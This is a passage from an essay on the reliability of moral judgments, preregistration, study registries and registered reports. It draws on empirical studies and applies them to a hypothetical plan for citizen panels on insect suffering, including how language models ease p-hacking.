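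Among the 288 people in the analysis, 49% of ratings changed, by an average of almost two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. More than half (54%) reversed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, similar to the figures for other questionnaires about morality, so ratings of these dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable.

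Changing one's mind is harmless, and often admirable, if it comes from thinking again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this by bringing participants back for a third round, with 241 people in the final analysis. They expected reasoned changes to last, but ratings that had changed in the second round had about three times the odds of changing in the third as ratings that had not. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would change. Only 16% of participants reported changing their minds about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

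Some of the instability may be measurement error. A person with a steady opinion might choose 3 one week and 5 the next because the scale is too crude to express it precisely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this possibility seriously and can't rule it out with their data. Measurement error would still be a problem for a reflection plan, because the plan can record only the answer a person gives on the day.

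Some philosophers reply that trained ethicists judge more reliably than members of the public. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this "expertise defence" in a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Moral philosophers and laypeople read five scenarios, each worded in one of two ways that should make no moral difference. In one scenario, Carl can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants rated the claim that Carl should do so, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the others, the claim ended with "the fisherman being killed".

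Across all five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The wording affected philosophers most clearly in a well-known problem about programmes to fight a disease, which describes the outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. The shark wording significantly affected only the laypeople, though Horvath and Wiegmann admit that this result would not be significant after correcting for testing five scenarios. In the earlier *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that professional philosophers were substantially affected by the wording of cases, and that the order in which they read the cases affected them too.

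One of the five framings had no detectable effect on either group, and expertise may protect against particular kinds of wording. But Horvath and Wiegmann point out that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which of their judgments are vulnerable to framing.

### Whether people give up the principle or the case

Few researchers have observed people carrying out reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022) describes a 600-person online experiment on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Participants endorsed as many general principles as they liked and then judged specific cases. Whenever a judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, the researchers asked them to choose between revoking the principle, revising the judgment and leaving the conflict unresolved.

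The chapter *Concrete Over Abstract* (2022) reports results from 543 participants. They were significantly more likely to give up the principle than the judgment. When participants saw the cases first, fewer of them endorsed either of two utilitarian principles (utilitarianism judges outcomes by total or average well-being). The order had no significant effect on the other principles.

This is a single study of laypeople in a difficult area, and it did not give participants the option of amending a principle without abandoning it, which philosophers do most often. Still, it suggests that people usually resolve conflicts between cases and principles in one direction. It also suggests that an organiser who presents cases first may get less support for some principles than one who presents principles first, though both could defend their order.

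### Buckwalter's comparison with the replication crisis

In the replication crisis, scientists repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results. Buckwalter (2022), in *The replication crisis and philosophy*, argues that philosophy probably has the same problem because philosophers use the same practices that caused it. He starts by comparing thought experiments to laboratory experiments. A philosopher writes a short story, varies one feature of it, and treats the resulting judgment as evidence for or against a theory. Social psychologists often do the same with a questionnaire and more participants.

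Philosophers usually test a thought experiment only on themselves, a few colleagues, and the editor and reviewers, and they seldom check whether others share their judgments. They are free to choose every word of the story, they receive little training in constructing cases, and they advance their careers with examples that support or refute a theory. They also rarely report the versions that failed to produce the judgment they wanted, so readers cannot tell how many they tried.

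Buckwalter illustrates the danger with two stories about a man named Keith, who wonders whether his bank will be open on Saturday. When little depends on it, Keith says he knows it will. When a lot depends on it, he says he doesn't know. Many philosophers have held that both statements seem true, and concluded that the standard for knowledge rises with the stakes. But the stories also differ in what Keith says, and a controlled experiment found that this difference produced the expected pattern even when the stakes stayed the same. In a separate study of about 4,500 people, researchers did not find the effect of stakes at 16 of 19 sites around the world.

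Buckwalter mentions one important limit of the analogy, which is that a single successful case can be enough in philosophy. If someone claims that lying is always wrong, one convincing example of a permissible lie refutes them, however many unconvincing ones the author threw away. The discarded versions matter when the judgment about the successful case is uncertain. An author who keeps rewriting a story may eventually find a wording that persuades readers for reasons unrelated to the theory, just as a researcher who tests enough useless remedies will find one that seems to work. Chatbots make this search easy, since they can write new versions for as long as the user keeps asking.

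Buckwalter's argument is also indirect. He shows that philosophers share the scientists' habits, but he has no count of how many philosophical conclusions are wrong as a result. His closest evidence comes from experimental philosophy, in which researchers ask large groups of people for their judgments about cases. When a selection of these studies was repeated, nearly three in four held up, a good record by the standards of social science. Buckwalter takes this as a reason for other philosophers to adopt similar methods.

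He proposes larger and more diverse teams, better training in writing cases and using controls, and journals that publish failures, including failed attempts to construct a case that a theory needs. He also suggests that philosophers preregister their projects by stating the question, the hypotheses and the sources of evidence, such as logical inference, history, personal experience or judgments about cases. He thinks that early-career researchers could benefit most, especially if colleagues comment on the plan. He does not claim that preregistration would stop authors from searching for a convenient case, and a plan that lists only "judgments about cases" as evidence would not stop them.

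### Six panels and three verdict rules

The organisers of the insect panels need to fix the wording of the question in their reflection plan, because wording can move judgments. They also need to fix the order of the briefings, because the order of principles and cases can affect which principles people endorse. Fixing the day of the final vote helps less. If panel members changed their judgments as often as the participants in the dilemma study, about two of the fifteen would vote differently a week later. That could reverse an 8 to 7 vote, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The plan also has no rule for what members should do when a principle and a case conflict.

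The effect of the verdict rule is the easiest to calculate. If we again treat the panels as independent coin flips, they meet the published rule of at least four endorsements out of six 34% of the time.

Now suppose that the organisers, after counting the votes, would also accept the view if at least two of the first three panels endorsed it. That happens in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. The published rule adds only the three combinations in which exactly one of the first three panels and all of the last three endorse the view, for a total of 35 of 64, or 55%. If the organisers would also accept the view when at least two of the last three panels endorsed it, they would reject it only when both groups of three fell short, so they would accept it 1 − (½ × ½) = 75% of the time. The published rule would then add nothing, since any four endorsements must include at least two from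 the same group.

The organisers don't need to be dishonest. Imagine that the first two panels endorse the view and the other four reject it. The organisers then learn that a newspaper ran a sympathetic feature on insect farmers just before the fourth panel met. It seems reasonable to set aside the last three panels, whose members may have read it, and doing so changes the result from four to two against the view to two to one in favour. If the votes had gone the other way, they might have barely noticed the feature. This is a forking path, because the organisers apply only one rule but would have applied another to different votes.

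The same calculation works for panels that lean one way:

| Rules that the organisers would accept | Panels that endorse 30% of the time | Coin-flip panels | Panels that endorse 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | 7% | 34% | 74% |
| Four of six, or two of the first three | 23% | 55% | 85% |
| Any of the above, or two of the last three | 39% | 75% | 95% |

The extra rules make the most difference, relative to the published one, when the panels lean against the view. A verdict that would succeed 7% of the time under the published rule would succeed 39% of the time under the loosest. Organisers who wanted to reject the view could use the same freedom to make rejection more likely.

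These percentages show how easily the view wins, not how often a rule gives the wrong answer. A lenient rule is not a mistake in itself. If insect suffering does deserve substantial weight, the loosest rule reaches that conclusion more often than the stricter ones. The organisers could have published the loosest rule at the start, and readers would then have known how little a success meant. The problem arises when they announce that two of the first three panels endorsed the view and readers don't know that there were two other ways to succeed.

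The calculation also assumes that the panels are independent. If their shared briefings and AI model made all six panels always give the same answer, all of these rules would succeed equally often, so fixing the verdict rule in advance would make no difference.

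## Dated plans and their measured effect on published results

Fixing a verdict rule in advance reassures readers only if they can check that the organisers did so. For this purpose, scientists file their research plans in registries, which are databases that store each plan and record its filing date.

### What a dated entry does

Because the plan is dated, readers can tell which analyses were planned in advance. If a researcher registers the hypothesis that a remedy shortens colds in adults, and later reports that it works in people over 60, readers can see that the plan did not single out that age group.

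A registry entry also shows that a study exists even if nobody publishes it, so readers can ask what it found, although the entry doesn't contain the results. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* covers a sample of 169 studies registered by November 2017 on the Open Science Framework, a popular registry. At least four years later, 104 were public. The estimated share for all 9,172 studies in the registry is 58%. Researchers who explained why a study remained unpublished most often mentioned practical problems such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals.

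This works only if readers can see the entries, and registries differ in how much they reveal. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, compare the registries economists use. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a much smaller registry for research on alleged psychic abilities, run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh.

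| Registry | Who can see an entry | Changes after filing |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov (medical trials) | The public, under US disclosure rules | Registry keeps earlier versions |
| American Economic Association registry (randomised trials) | The public, though researchers can hide some fields until the trial ends | Registry keeps earlier versions |
| Open Science Framework (any field) | The public, after a private period of up to four years | Registry keeps earlier versions |
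| AsPredicted (any field) | Only people the researchers choose, for as long as they like | Researchers can change only the title |
| Koestler registry (parapsychology) | The public, once the administrators accept the plan | Nobody can change or withdraw a plan after testing starts |

A private entry can still prove when it was filed, because the researcher can reveal it when the paper comes out. But it leaves no public record of a study the researcher chooses not to report. A dishonest researcher could also file two opposite predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Imai and colleagues surveyed 519 researchers, mostly experimental economists. About 45% wanted researchers to decide whether and when to make an entry public, and 37% wanted every entry to become public automatically once data collection ends.

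### Registration without an analysis plan

"Preregistration" usually implies an analysis plan in psychology, but often doesn't in economics. The American Economic Association's registry requires only brief information about a trial and makes a pre-analysis plan optional. A complete plan specifies the outcome measures, the statistical models, how the researchers will clean the data and anything else that could affect whether a result is significant. A registration without a plan might leave open most of the 72 analyses that Simmons and colleagues counted in their simulation.

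For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan.

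They converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If nobody selected results for significance, about as many should fall just above 1.96 as just below it. An excess just above suggests that researchers adjusted analyses until their results became significant, or that journals preferred significant results. The method cannot distinguish between these two causes, and it misses p-hacking that pushes a result far past the threshold.

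Registration alone made almost no difference. Results near the threshold were two percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Brodeur and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely in unregistered trials.

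Among registered trials, results near the 5% significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the registration included a plan. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding:

- Results near the 10% threshold showed no such difference.
- Trials with plans did better than registered trials without them, but in the same threshold test they did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. The registered trials without plans may simply have been unusually poor.
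- Brodeur and colleagues had filed a plan for their own study, but it did not include this comparison. They added it after suggestions from other researchers and call it exploratory.

Economists nevertheless give preregistration a lot of credit. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, respondents rated the credibility of a significant result on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.59 if the researchers had preregistered the test and 6.99 if they had not. The survey deliberately used one definition to cover both bare registrations and detailed plans, so it doesn't show how much credit respondents would give a registration with no plan. Brodeur and colleagues worry that many readers do not know how little a registration can contain.

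### Heart trials before and after 2000

Economists could choose whether to attach a plan. Medical researchers began registering trials at roughly the same time as one another, so trials from before and after the change can be compared. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of these, 30 were published before 2000, none of them registered in advance of publication, and 25 were published later, all of them registered in advance.

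| Effect on the trial's main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Before that, they could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the point of the trial. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved an outcome related to heart disease other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main outcomes, roughly half of the later trials could have reported a benefit, which is close to the earlier rate.

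Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Selective publication is also unlikely, because trials this large nearly always get published. But Kaplan and Irvin accept that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become more directly involved in running trials. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

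In their list of trials, about half of the earlier ones measured a physical indicator such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while all but four of the later ones counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Indicators are often easier to improve, but this shift cannot explain the whole decline, because the share of event-counting trials that showed a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

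Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Wiseman and Watt cite two analyses in which unregistered trials showed larger effects than registered ones, and another that found no difference. Brodeur and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which Fang and colleagues found no sign that medical journals' registration requirements had changed the number of p-values close to the significance thresholds.

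### Two comparisons that disagree

Three earlier comparisons in psychology found fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in others. All three included registered reports, so they don't show the effect of ordinary preregistration alone. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues identify only one comparison that left registered reports out. It paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 studies on related topics published in the same year without preregistration.

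The proportion of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. A power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, appeared in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116.

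The two figures for positive results are not quite comparable. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. Ordinary papers don't list their hypotheses as clearly, so the researchers counted almost every test in the results section. Many of these were probably minor tests that were less likely to succeed, which would make the figure for ordinary papers too low.

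Wiseman and Watt compared parapsychology studies in the Koestler registry with unregistered studies that the same nine journals published over the same period. The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, and the unregistered studies supported 95 of 204 (46.6%). At least one hypothesis was supported in 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones.

Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists doubt that the effects exist. If the effects don't exist, sound experiments tested at the 5% level should support about 5 hypotheses in 100. Both 46.6% and 16% are far above that, so registration cannot have removed every source of false positives. Wiseman and Watt point out that a plan doesn't prevent experimental flaws, such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses. Some disappointing results may also be missing. Of the 53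 registered studies that set out to test a hypothesis, the researchers had discontinued five and not yet reported results for eight. Readers know about these 13 studies only because the registry is public.

Wiseman and Watt suggest that the Koestler registry succeeds where others fail because its administrators review each plan. Watt and Kennedy modelled the registry on the standards for registering clinical trials, as they describe in *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* (2015). Administrators ask for changes to almost every submission. The explanation is plausible and fits the finding in economics that detailed plans matter more than registration alone. But Watt co-founded the registry, and she and Wiseman decided for themselves which hypotheses counted as supported. They call their findings indicative rather than definitive.

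### Why self-selection could produce either pattern

None of these comparisons is a randomized experiment. Researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't, and those differences could make preregistration look better or worse than it is.

Careful researchers may be more willing to preregister, and they would have produced fewer false positives even without dated plans. This could account for some of the gap in parapsychology.

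The opposite can also happen if researchers preregister the hypotheses they are most confident about. Suppose that both groups in a comparison run 100 studies, and that a study of a real effect detects it 80% of the time:

- **Without preregistration**, 30 of the hypotheses are true, and flexible analysis gives a false positive for 30% of the rest. The studies produce 24 true positives and 21 false ones, or 45 in total.
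- **With preregistration**, 55 of the hypotheses are true, and strict analysis gives a false positive for 5% of the rest. The studies produce 44 true positives and about 2 false ones, or 46 in total.

The totals are almost identical, but nearly half of the positive results in the first group are false, compared with hardly any in the second. The matched comparison in psychology could therefore conceal a large benefit or equally reflect none, and counting positive results cannot settle which.

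Researchers' motives also complicate the comparisons. Among the economists in the survey who had preregistered a study but did not favour the practice, 75% said they did it because top journals require or recommend it. Researchers who register reluctantly may file as little as possible, which could explain why registered trials without plans did so badly in Brodeur and colleagues' data. The mix of people who preregister is also changing quickly. Imai and colleagues counted 7 papers with preregistered experiments in 19 economics journals in 2017, and more than 170 in 2023. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credible results might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

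### What "before" requires

A time stamp proves when someone filed a plan, but not what that person already knew. Pick and colleagues note that a researcher could finish an analysis and then preregister it, which would be misconduct. Honest researchers can also know too much about their data before they write a plan. Some plan analyses of data that other people collected years ago, and it is hard to check whether they had already looked at the data.

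Trials that count as registered in advance may not have been registered before they began. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if researchers had registered it before its end date. When they required registration before the start date, only 29 articles qualified, and these still showed an excess of results just above the 5% threshold. In Kaplan and Irvin's study, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers must have registered those trials after the work had started, though perhaps before anyone had compared the treatment groups.

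Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics but before recording which trials were preregistered. Because they could not prove that they had run no analyses by then, they asked readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

A plan doesn't serve its purpose if the researcher writes it after seeing the data. The researcher described earlier, who tests only the more promising of two equally noisy samples, gets a false positive 9.75% of the time. That rate stays the same if the researcher looks at both samples and preregisters a test of the better one before running it, because the data still determined which sample to test.

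Language models make this problem much worse, because researchers can regenerate the data whenever they like. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that another experiment with human participants takes time and money, whereas another run with an AI system takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher can try dozens of prompts, keep the one that works and leave no record of the rest. To show how much this could matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models, like people, are influenced by an irrelevant number mentioned before a question. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Her preregistration template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses.

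Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter remedy. Researchers develop their method on existing models, register it, and then run the real test on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they cannot tune the method to the model used in the test.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues asked language models to judge which peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct answer was none. They tried 11 set-ups and counted a false finding whenever a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI. In a second task, models judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. Across 20 models, a set-up that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so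 on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. Thomas and colleagues then registered the study in March 2026, as they advise others to do. Seven set-ups had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on the first suitable model released after registration.

These results also show that registering a plan before the data exist protects against luck, which nobody can predict, but not against a bias the planner already knows about. If a researcher knows that people approve of diverting the shark more often when the question mentions the swimmers who will be saved, they can preregister that wording and correctly predict strong approval. The result would reappear in every new sample, because the bias is in the question. About a quarter of the misleading set-ups in the study by Thomas and colleagues also worked on the next model.

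### A registry for the six panels

A public registry would help people judge the insect panels' verdict. If the organisers set aside the last three panels because of a newspaper feature, anyone could see that the plan did not allow for it. If they noticed that younger members were more sympathetic to insects, readers would know the finding was unplanned.

The greatest benefit of a compulsory public registry would be a record of abandoned or repeated reflections. Suppose again that each panel is an independent coin flip, so that a set of six panels meets the published rule 34% of the time. Organisers who dislike the verdict could convene six new panels under a new plan and announce only the second result. The chance of at least one favourable verdict is 57% with two attempts and 72% with three. The organisers would have dated and faithfully followed the plan behind the verdict they announced,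 so a reader who saw only that plan would suspect nothing. The registry would show all three attempts, provided that the organisers could not convene a panel without registering it.

Organisers might not need to repeat the real panels, because they could ask an AI system to simulate them with different wordings and orders for the briefings before choosing a plan. Suppose the simulations lead them to expect each panel to endorse the view 50% of the time under their first draft, 60% if the arguments in favour come last, and 70% if they also reword the question. If these forecasts are right, the chance of at least four endorsements rises from 34% to 54% and then to 74%. The organisers could publish the third version before any vote, follow it exactly and report the votes honestly, even though they chose it for the verdict it was likely to produce.

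It is uncertain how well AI systems can forecast a real panel's verdict. Vaccaro cites studies in which AI agents' responses resembled those of people, but her own simulation shows that the answers can depend strongly on the set-up. Still, the organisers would only need to know which of two reasonable wordings favours the view more, and they might learn that from published research on framing, without any AI.

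The organisers could reduce the problem by listing every rehearsal in the plan, including the wordings they tried and the verdicts they expected. They could also draw lots between reasonable versions after publishing the plan, so they could not choose the most favourable one. Following Thomas and colleagues, they could replace the named AI model in item 4 with a rule that selects the first suitable model released after the plan's date. That would prevent them from exploiting one model's peculiarities, but they would have to use an assistant they had not tested on this task. It would not help with wording that sways the panel members themselves, whichever model they talk to.

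Forecasts are an even bigger problem for Yudkowsky's procedure, which replaces deliberation with a forecast. His limit of three tries would depend on a record of every run, including those the programmers would call tests.

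## Registered reports: approving a study before its results exist

A dated plan shows what researchers intended, but most registries accept bad plans as readily as good ones, and a journal can still reject a study for having dull results. Registered reports address both problems by having peer review and the journal's decision come before the results. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, reports that more than 300 journals offer the format.

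### The two stages of review

Suppose a researcher wants to test a cold remedy on 40 people. At Stage 1, reviewers read the question, the theory behind it, the hypotheses, the methods, the analysis plan and any pilot data. They may say that a study this small would probably miss a modest benefit, and ask for 200 participants. In ordinary peer review, this comment would come too late because the researcher would already have run the study.

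Reviewers also want to know that the study will be informative whatever the result. *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026), from the Journal of Consumer Research, suggests that researchers show this by using pilot data to check that their measures work, calculating the smallest effect the study could detect, and writing down what they would conclude from every possible result. The guidelines call for particular care with null results. If the remedy shows no benefit, it may be useless, or the study may have been too small to detect the benefit.

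When a plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, which is called in-principle acceptance. The researchers usually register the approved plan and then collect their data. They can make only minor changes to the plan after that, and an editor has to approve them.

| | Stage 1, before the data | Stage 2, after the data |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers read | Question, theory, hypotheses, methods, analysis plan, pilot data | The approved plan with the results, the discussion and any unplanned analyses, labelled as such |
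| What can lead to rejection | An unimportant question, or methods that cannot answer it | Departures from the plan, failed quality checks, conclusions that the evidence does not support |
| What cannot | Results, since none exist | Disappointing results, or new doubts about the theory or methods |

A reviewer who learns at Stage 2 that the remedy failed may rightly suspect that the dose was too low, but can no longer block publication for that reason. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, illustrates why journals need this rule with a 1977 study by Mahoney, in which reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theories.

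Journals can hide results from reviewers without preregistration, as *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out. An editor removes the results from a finished paper before sending it out. Chambers and Tzavella count at least 13 journals that offer this option. Hiding the results stops reviewers from favouring exciting ones, but the researchers have already seen the data and may have tried several analyses, and reviewers can no longer improve the design. A registered report is reviewed before the data exist, so neither the researchers nor the reviewers can know the results.

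### A parapsychology journal in the 1970s

In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that researchers write up each experiment before running it, leaving out only the data and their interpretation. They would begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the paper. Johnson and his colleague Sybo Schouten then founded the European Journal of Parapsychology, which printed such papers alongside ordinary ones from 1976 until the early 1990s.

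Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*, compared papers the journal's editors had accepted in advance with its ordinary papers. Wiseman and Watt coded the papers without knowing which kind each was. In the papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) had significant support, against 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary papers. The gap remained after they allowed for publication date and the type of psychic ability under test.

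If psychic abilities do not exist, chance alone could explain the 8.4%. But the journal had no second round of review and, as far as Wiseman and colleagues know, kept no copies of the original plans, so nobody can now check how closely the researchers followed them.

### Positive results in registered and ordinary reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, made the best-known comparison of registered reports with ordinary papers in mainstream psychology. They collected all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. To treat every paper alike, they looked only at its first hypothesis, which the results supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Preregistration without peer review made almost no difference to the share of positive results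 in the matched psychology studies described earlier.

Looking only at first hypotheses could exaggerate the gap, because researchers may put their successes first in ordinary papers but have to keep the order they chose before the results in registered reports. Registered reports may also appear in journals with stricter standards for all their papers. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis addresses both problems by counting every hypothesis and matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. Among the papers that stated hypotheses, the average share with full or partial support was 46% in registered reports and 78% in ordinary papers. The gap is smaller than in the earlier study but still large. O'Mahony acknowledges that the coders knew which papers were registered reports and that she did not preregister the comparison.

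A newer study, itself a registered report, covers sport and exercise science. In *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that registered reports supported 54% of their hypotheses and ordinary papers supported 79%. For each paper's first hypothesis, the figures were 70% and 86%, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.095). The field had only ten suitable registered reports, so one or two unusual papers could have changed these figures substantially.

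### Why registered reports support fewer hypotheses

The hopeful explanation for the gap is that registered reports remove bias. Researchers can't drop a failed hypothesis that reviewers have already read, and journals can't reject a paper because its result is negative. Scheel and colleagues consider this a plausible factor, but other differences between the papers could also produce the gap.

Researchers often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies, sometimes because they doubt them. According to O'Mahony, 58% of the registered reports in Scheel and colleagues' sample were replications, compared with under 3% of the ordinary papers. Leaving out the replications raises the share of positive results in registered reports only to about 50%, so replications account for little of the gap between registered reports and ordinary papers.

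**Riskier hypotheses.** Chambers and Tzavella suggest that researchers with a guarantee of publication may test ideas they are less sure of. Nobody has measured how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, but arithmetic limits how much of the gap riskier hypotheses can explain. Suppose each hypothesis is judged by one test, which gives a positive result 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, only 80% of the results would be positive, so at least 16 of the 52 percentage points between the two kinds of paper must come from something other than risk. If 90% of the hypotheses were true, honest reporting would give 72.5% positive results, and nearly half of the gap would need another explanation.

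If psychic abilities do not exist, every hypothesis about them is equally false, so testing safer ideas cannot explain why the ordinary papers in the parapsychology journal had more successes.

O'Mahony also compared manipulation checks, which test whether a treatment worked as intended, such as whether a frightening film frightened people. Among papers that reported such checks, registered reports passed 77% of them on average, compared with 95% for ordinary papers. Riskier hypotheses wouldn't explain this gap, since a riskier hypothesis about the effects of fear doesn't make a film less frightening. Selective reporting is a more natural explanation, although registered reports might also use less familiar treatments.

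As with ordinary preregistration, the people who choose registered reports may simply be more rigorous. Researchers can examine this by comparing registered reports with ordinary papers by the same people, as one study of research quality did.

### Blinded ratings of quality

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes this study, by Soderberg, Errington and colleagues. They chose 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time. Each of 353 researchers rated one registered report and one matched paper on 19 criteria, in random order, and judged the question and methods before reading the results.

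Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. The difference for novelty was small, and uncertain enough that ordinary papers might rate slightly higher. Chambers and Tzavella report that the pattern held even among raters who were sceptical or neutral about the format.

The study hid only some of the signs that a paper was a registered report, so raters may have recognised a few of these reports. Researchers may also save their best projects for the format, and comparing papers by the same people cannot rule this out. But one difference is hard to attribute to the authors' habits. O'Mahony notes that 90% of the registered reports in this study explained how the researchers had settled the sample size, compared with 29% of the ordinary papers by the same lead authors. Stage 1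 reviewers ask for this explanation, and researchers evidently do not always give it unprompted.

Soderberg and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because they did not assign studies to either format at random. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) sets out plans for a randomised trial. Until such a trial has results, the evidence strongly suggests that registered reports give readers a less selective record, but it can't show how much of the improvement the format itself causes.

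### Reviewing a reflection plan

Outside reviewers could assess the insect panels' plan in a similar way. The organisers might send the seven items to a biologist who studies insect pain, a specialist in citizen panels, an insect farmer and an animal welfare campaigner. If the farmer objects that the briefing on farming is one-sided, the organisers can't dismiss the objection as a reaction to an unwelcome result, because the panels haven't reached one yet. They can also still rewrite the briefing before the panels read it.

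Reviewers could ask the organisers to write down what each possible result would mean. The plan doesn't say, for example, what to conclude if only three of the six panels endorse the view. The public body might say that citizens were divided or that they rejected the view, and it would be tempted to choose between these descriptions after the vote.

Stage 2 also has a counterpart, in which reviewers could check the transcripts to see whether the AI assistant followed the plan's instruction to recommend no view. If the organisers decide in advance how many breaches would disqualify a panel, they can apply the same standard whether or not they like the panel's views. The reviewers should not know how the panel voted, or they may judge the AI's remarks more harshly when they dislike the outcome.

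Stage 1 review can still be biased, as it can at scientific journals. Reviewers don't know the verdict yet, but they know the question, and a reviewer who finds concern for insects ridiculous can reject the plan as unimportant. Reviewers could also use an AI system to forecast the verdict, then present their dislike of the predicted verdict as a criticism of the methods.

### Publishing a verdict and following it

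In-principle acceptance commits a journal to publish a paper, but it does not commit editors, reviewers or researchers to believe the findings. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 registered reports, each testing one hypothesis, and only one in ten hypotheses is true. If the studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses, they would produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones. More than a third of the positive results would be wrong, even if every journal kept its promise and every researcher followed the plan.

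A commitment to a reflection procedure usually requires more than reporting the outcome. Yudkowsky's AI would act on the result of its extrapolation, and in item 7 of the insect plan the organisers wrote "adopt the view" when they could have written "report the view".

| What happens | Promise to publish the verdict | Promise to follow the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four panels endorse the view | The public body reports this, then decides what to do | The public body must give insect suffering substantial weight |
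| Two panels endorse it | The public body reports the defeat, and may still strengthen the law | The public body may not adopt the view |
| Someone finds a serious factual error in a briefing after the vote | The public body publishes the verdict together with the correction | The public body acts on a verdict that rests on false information, or breaks its promise |

The promise to publish is valuable even if nobody acts on the verdict. Suppose 20 public bodies use the same plan and every panel's decision is a coin flip. Each body has a 34% chance of a favourable verdict, so about seven will get one by luck. If the bodies publish only favourable verdicts, readers will see seven successes and no failures. If all 20 have promised to publish, readers will also see the 13 failures, and will have much less reason to think that the procedure reveals anything about insects. If the bodies had promised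 to follow their verdicts, about seven would have changed their policy by chance.

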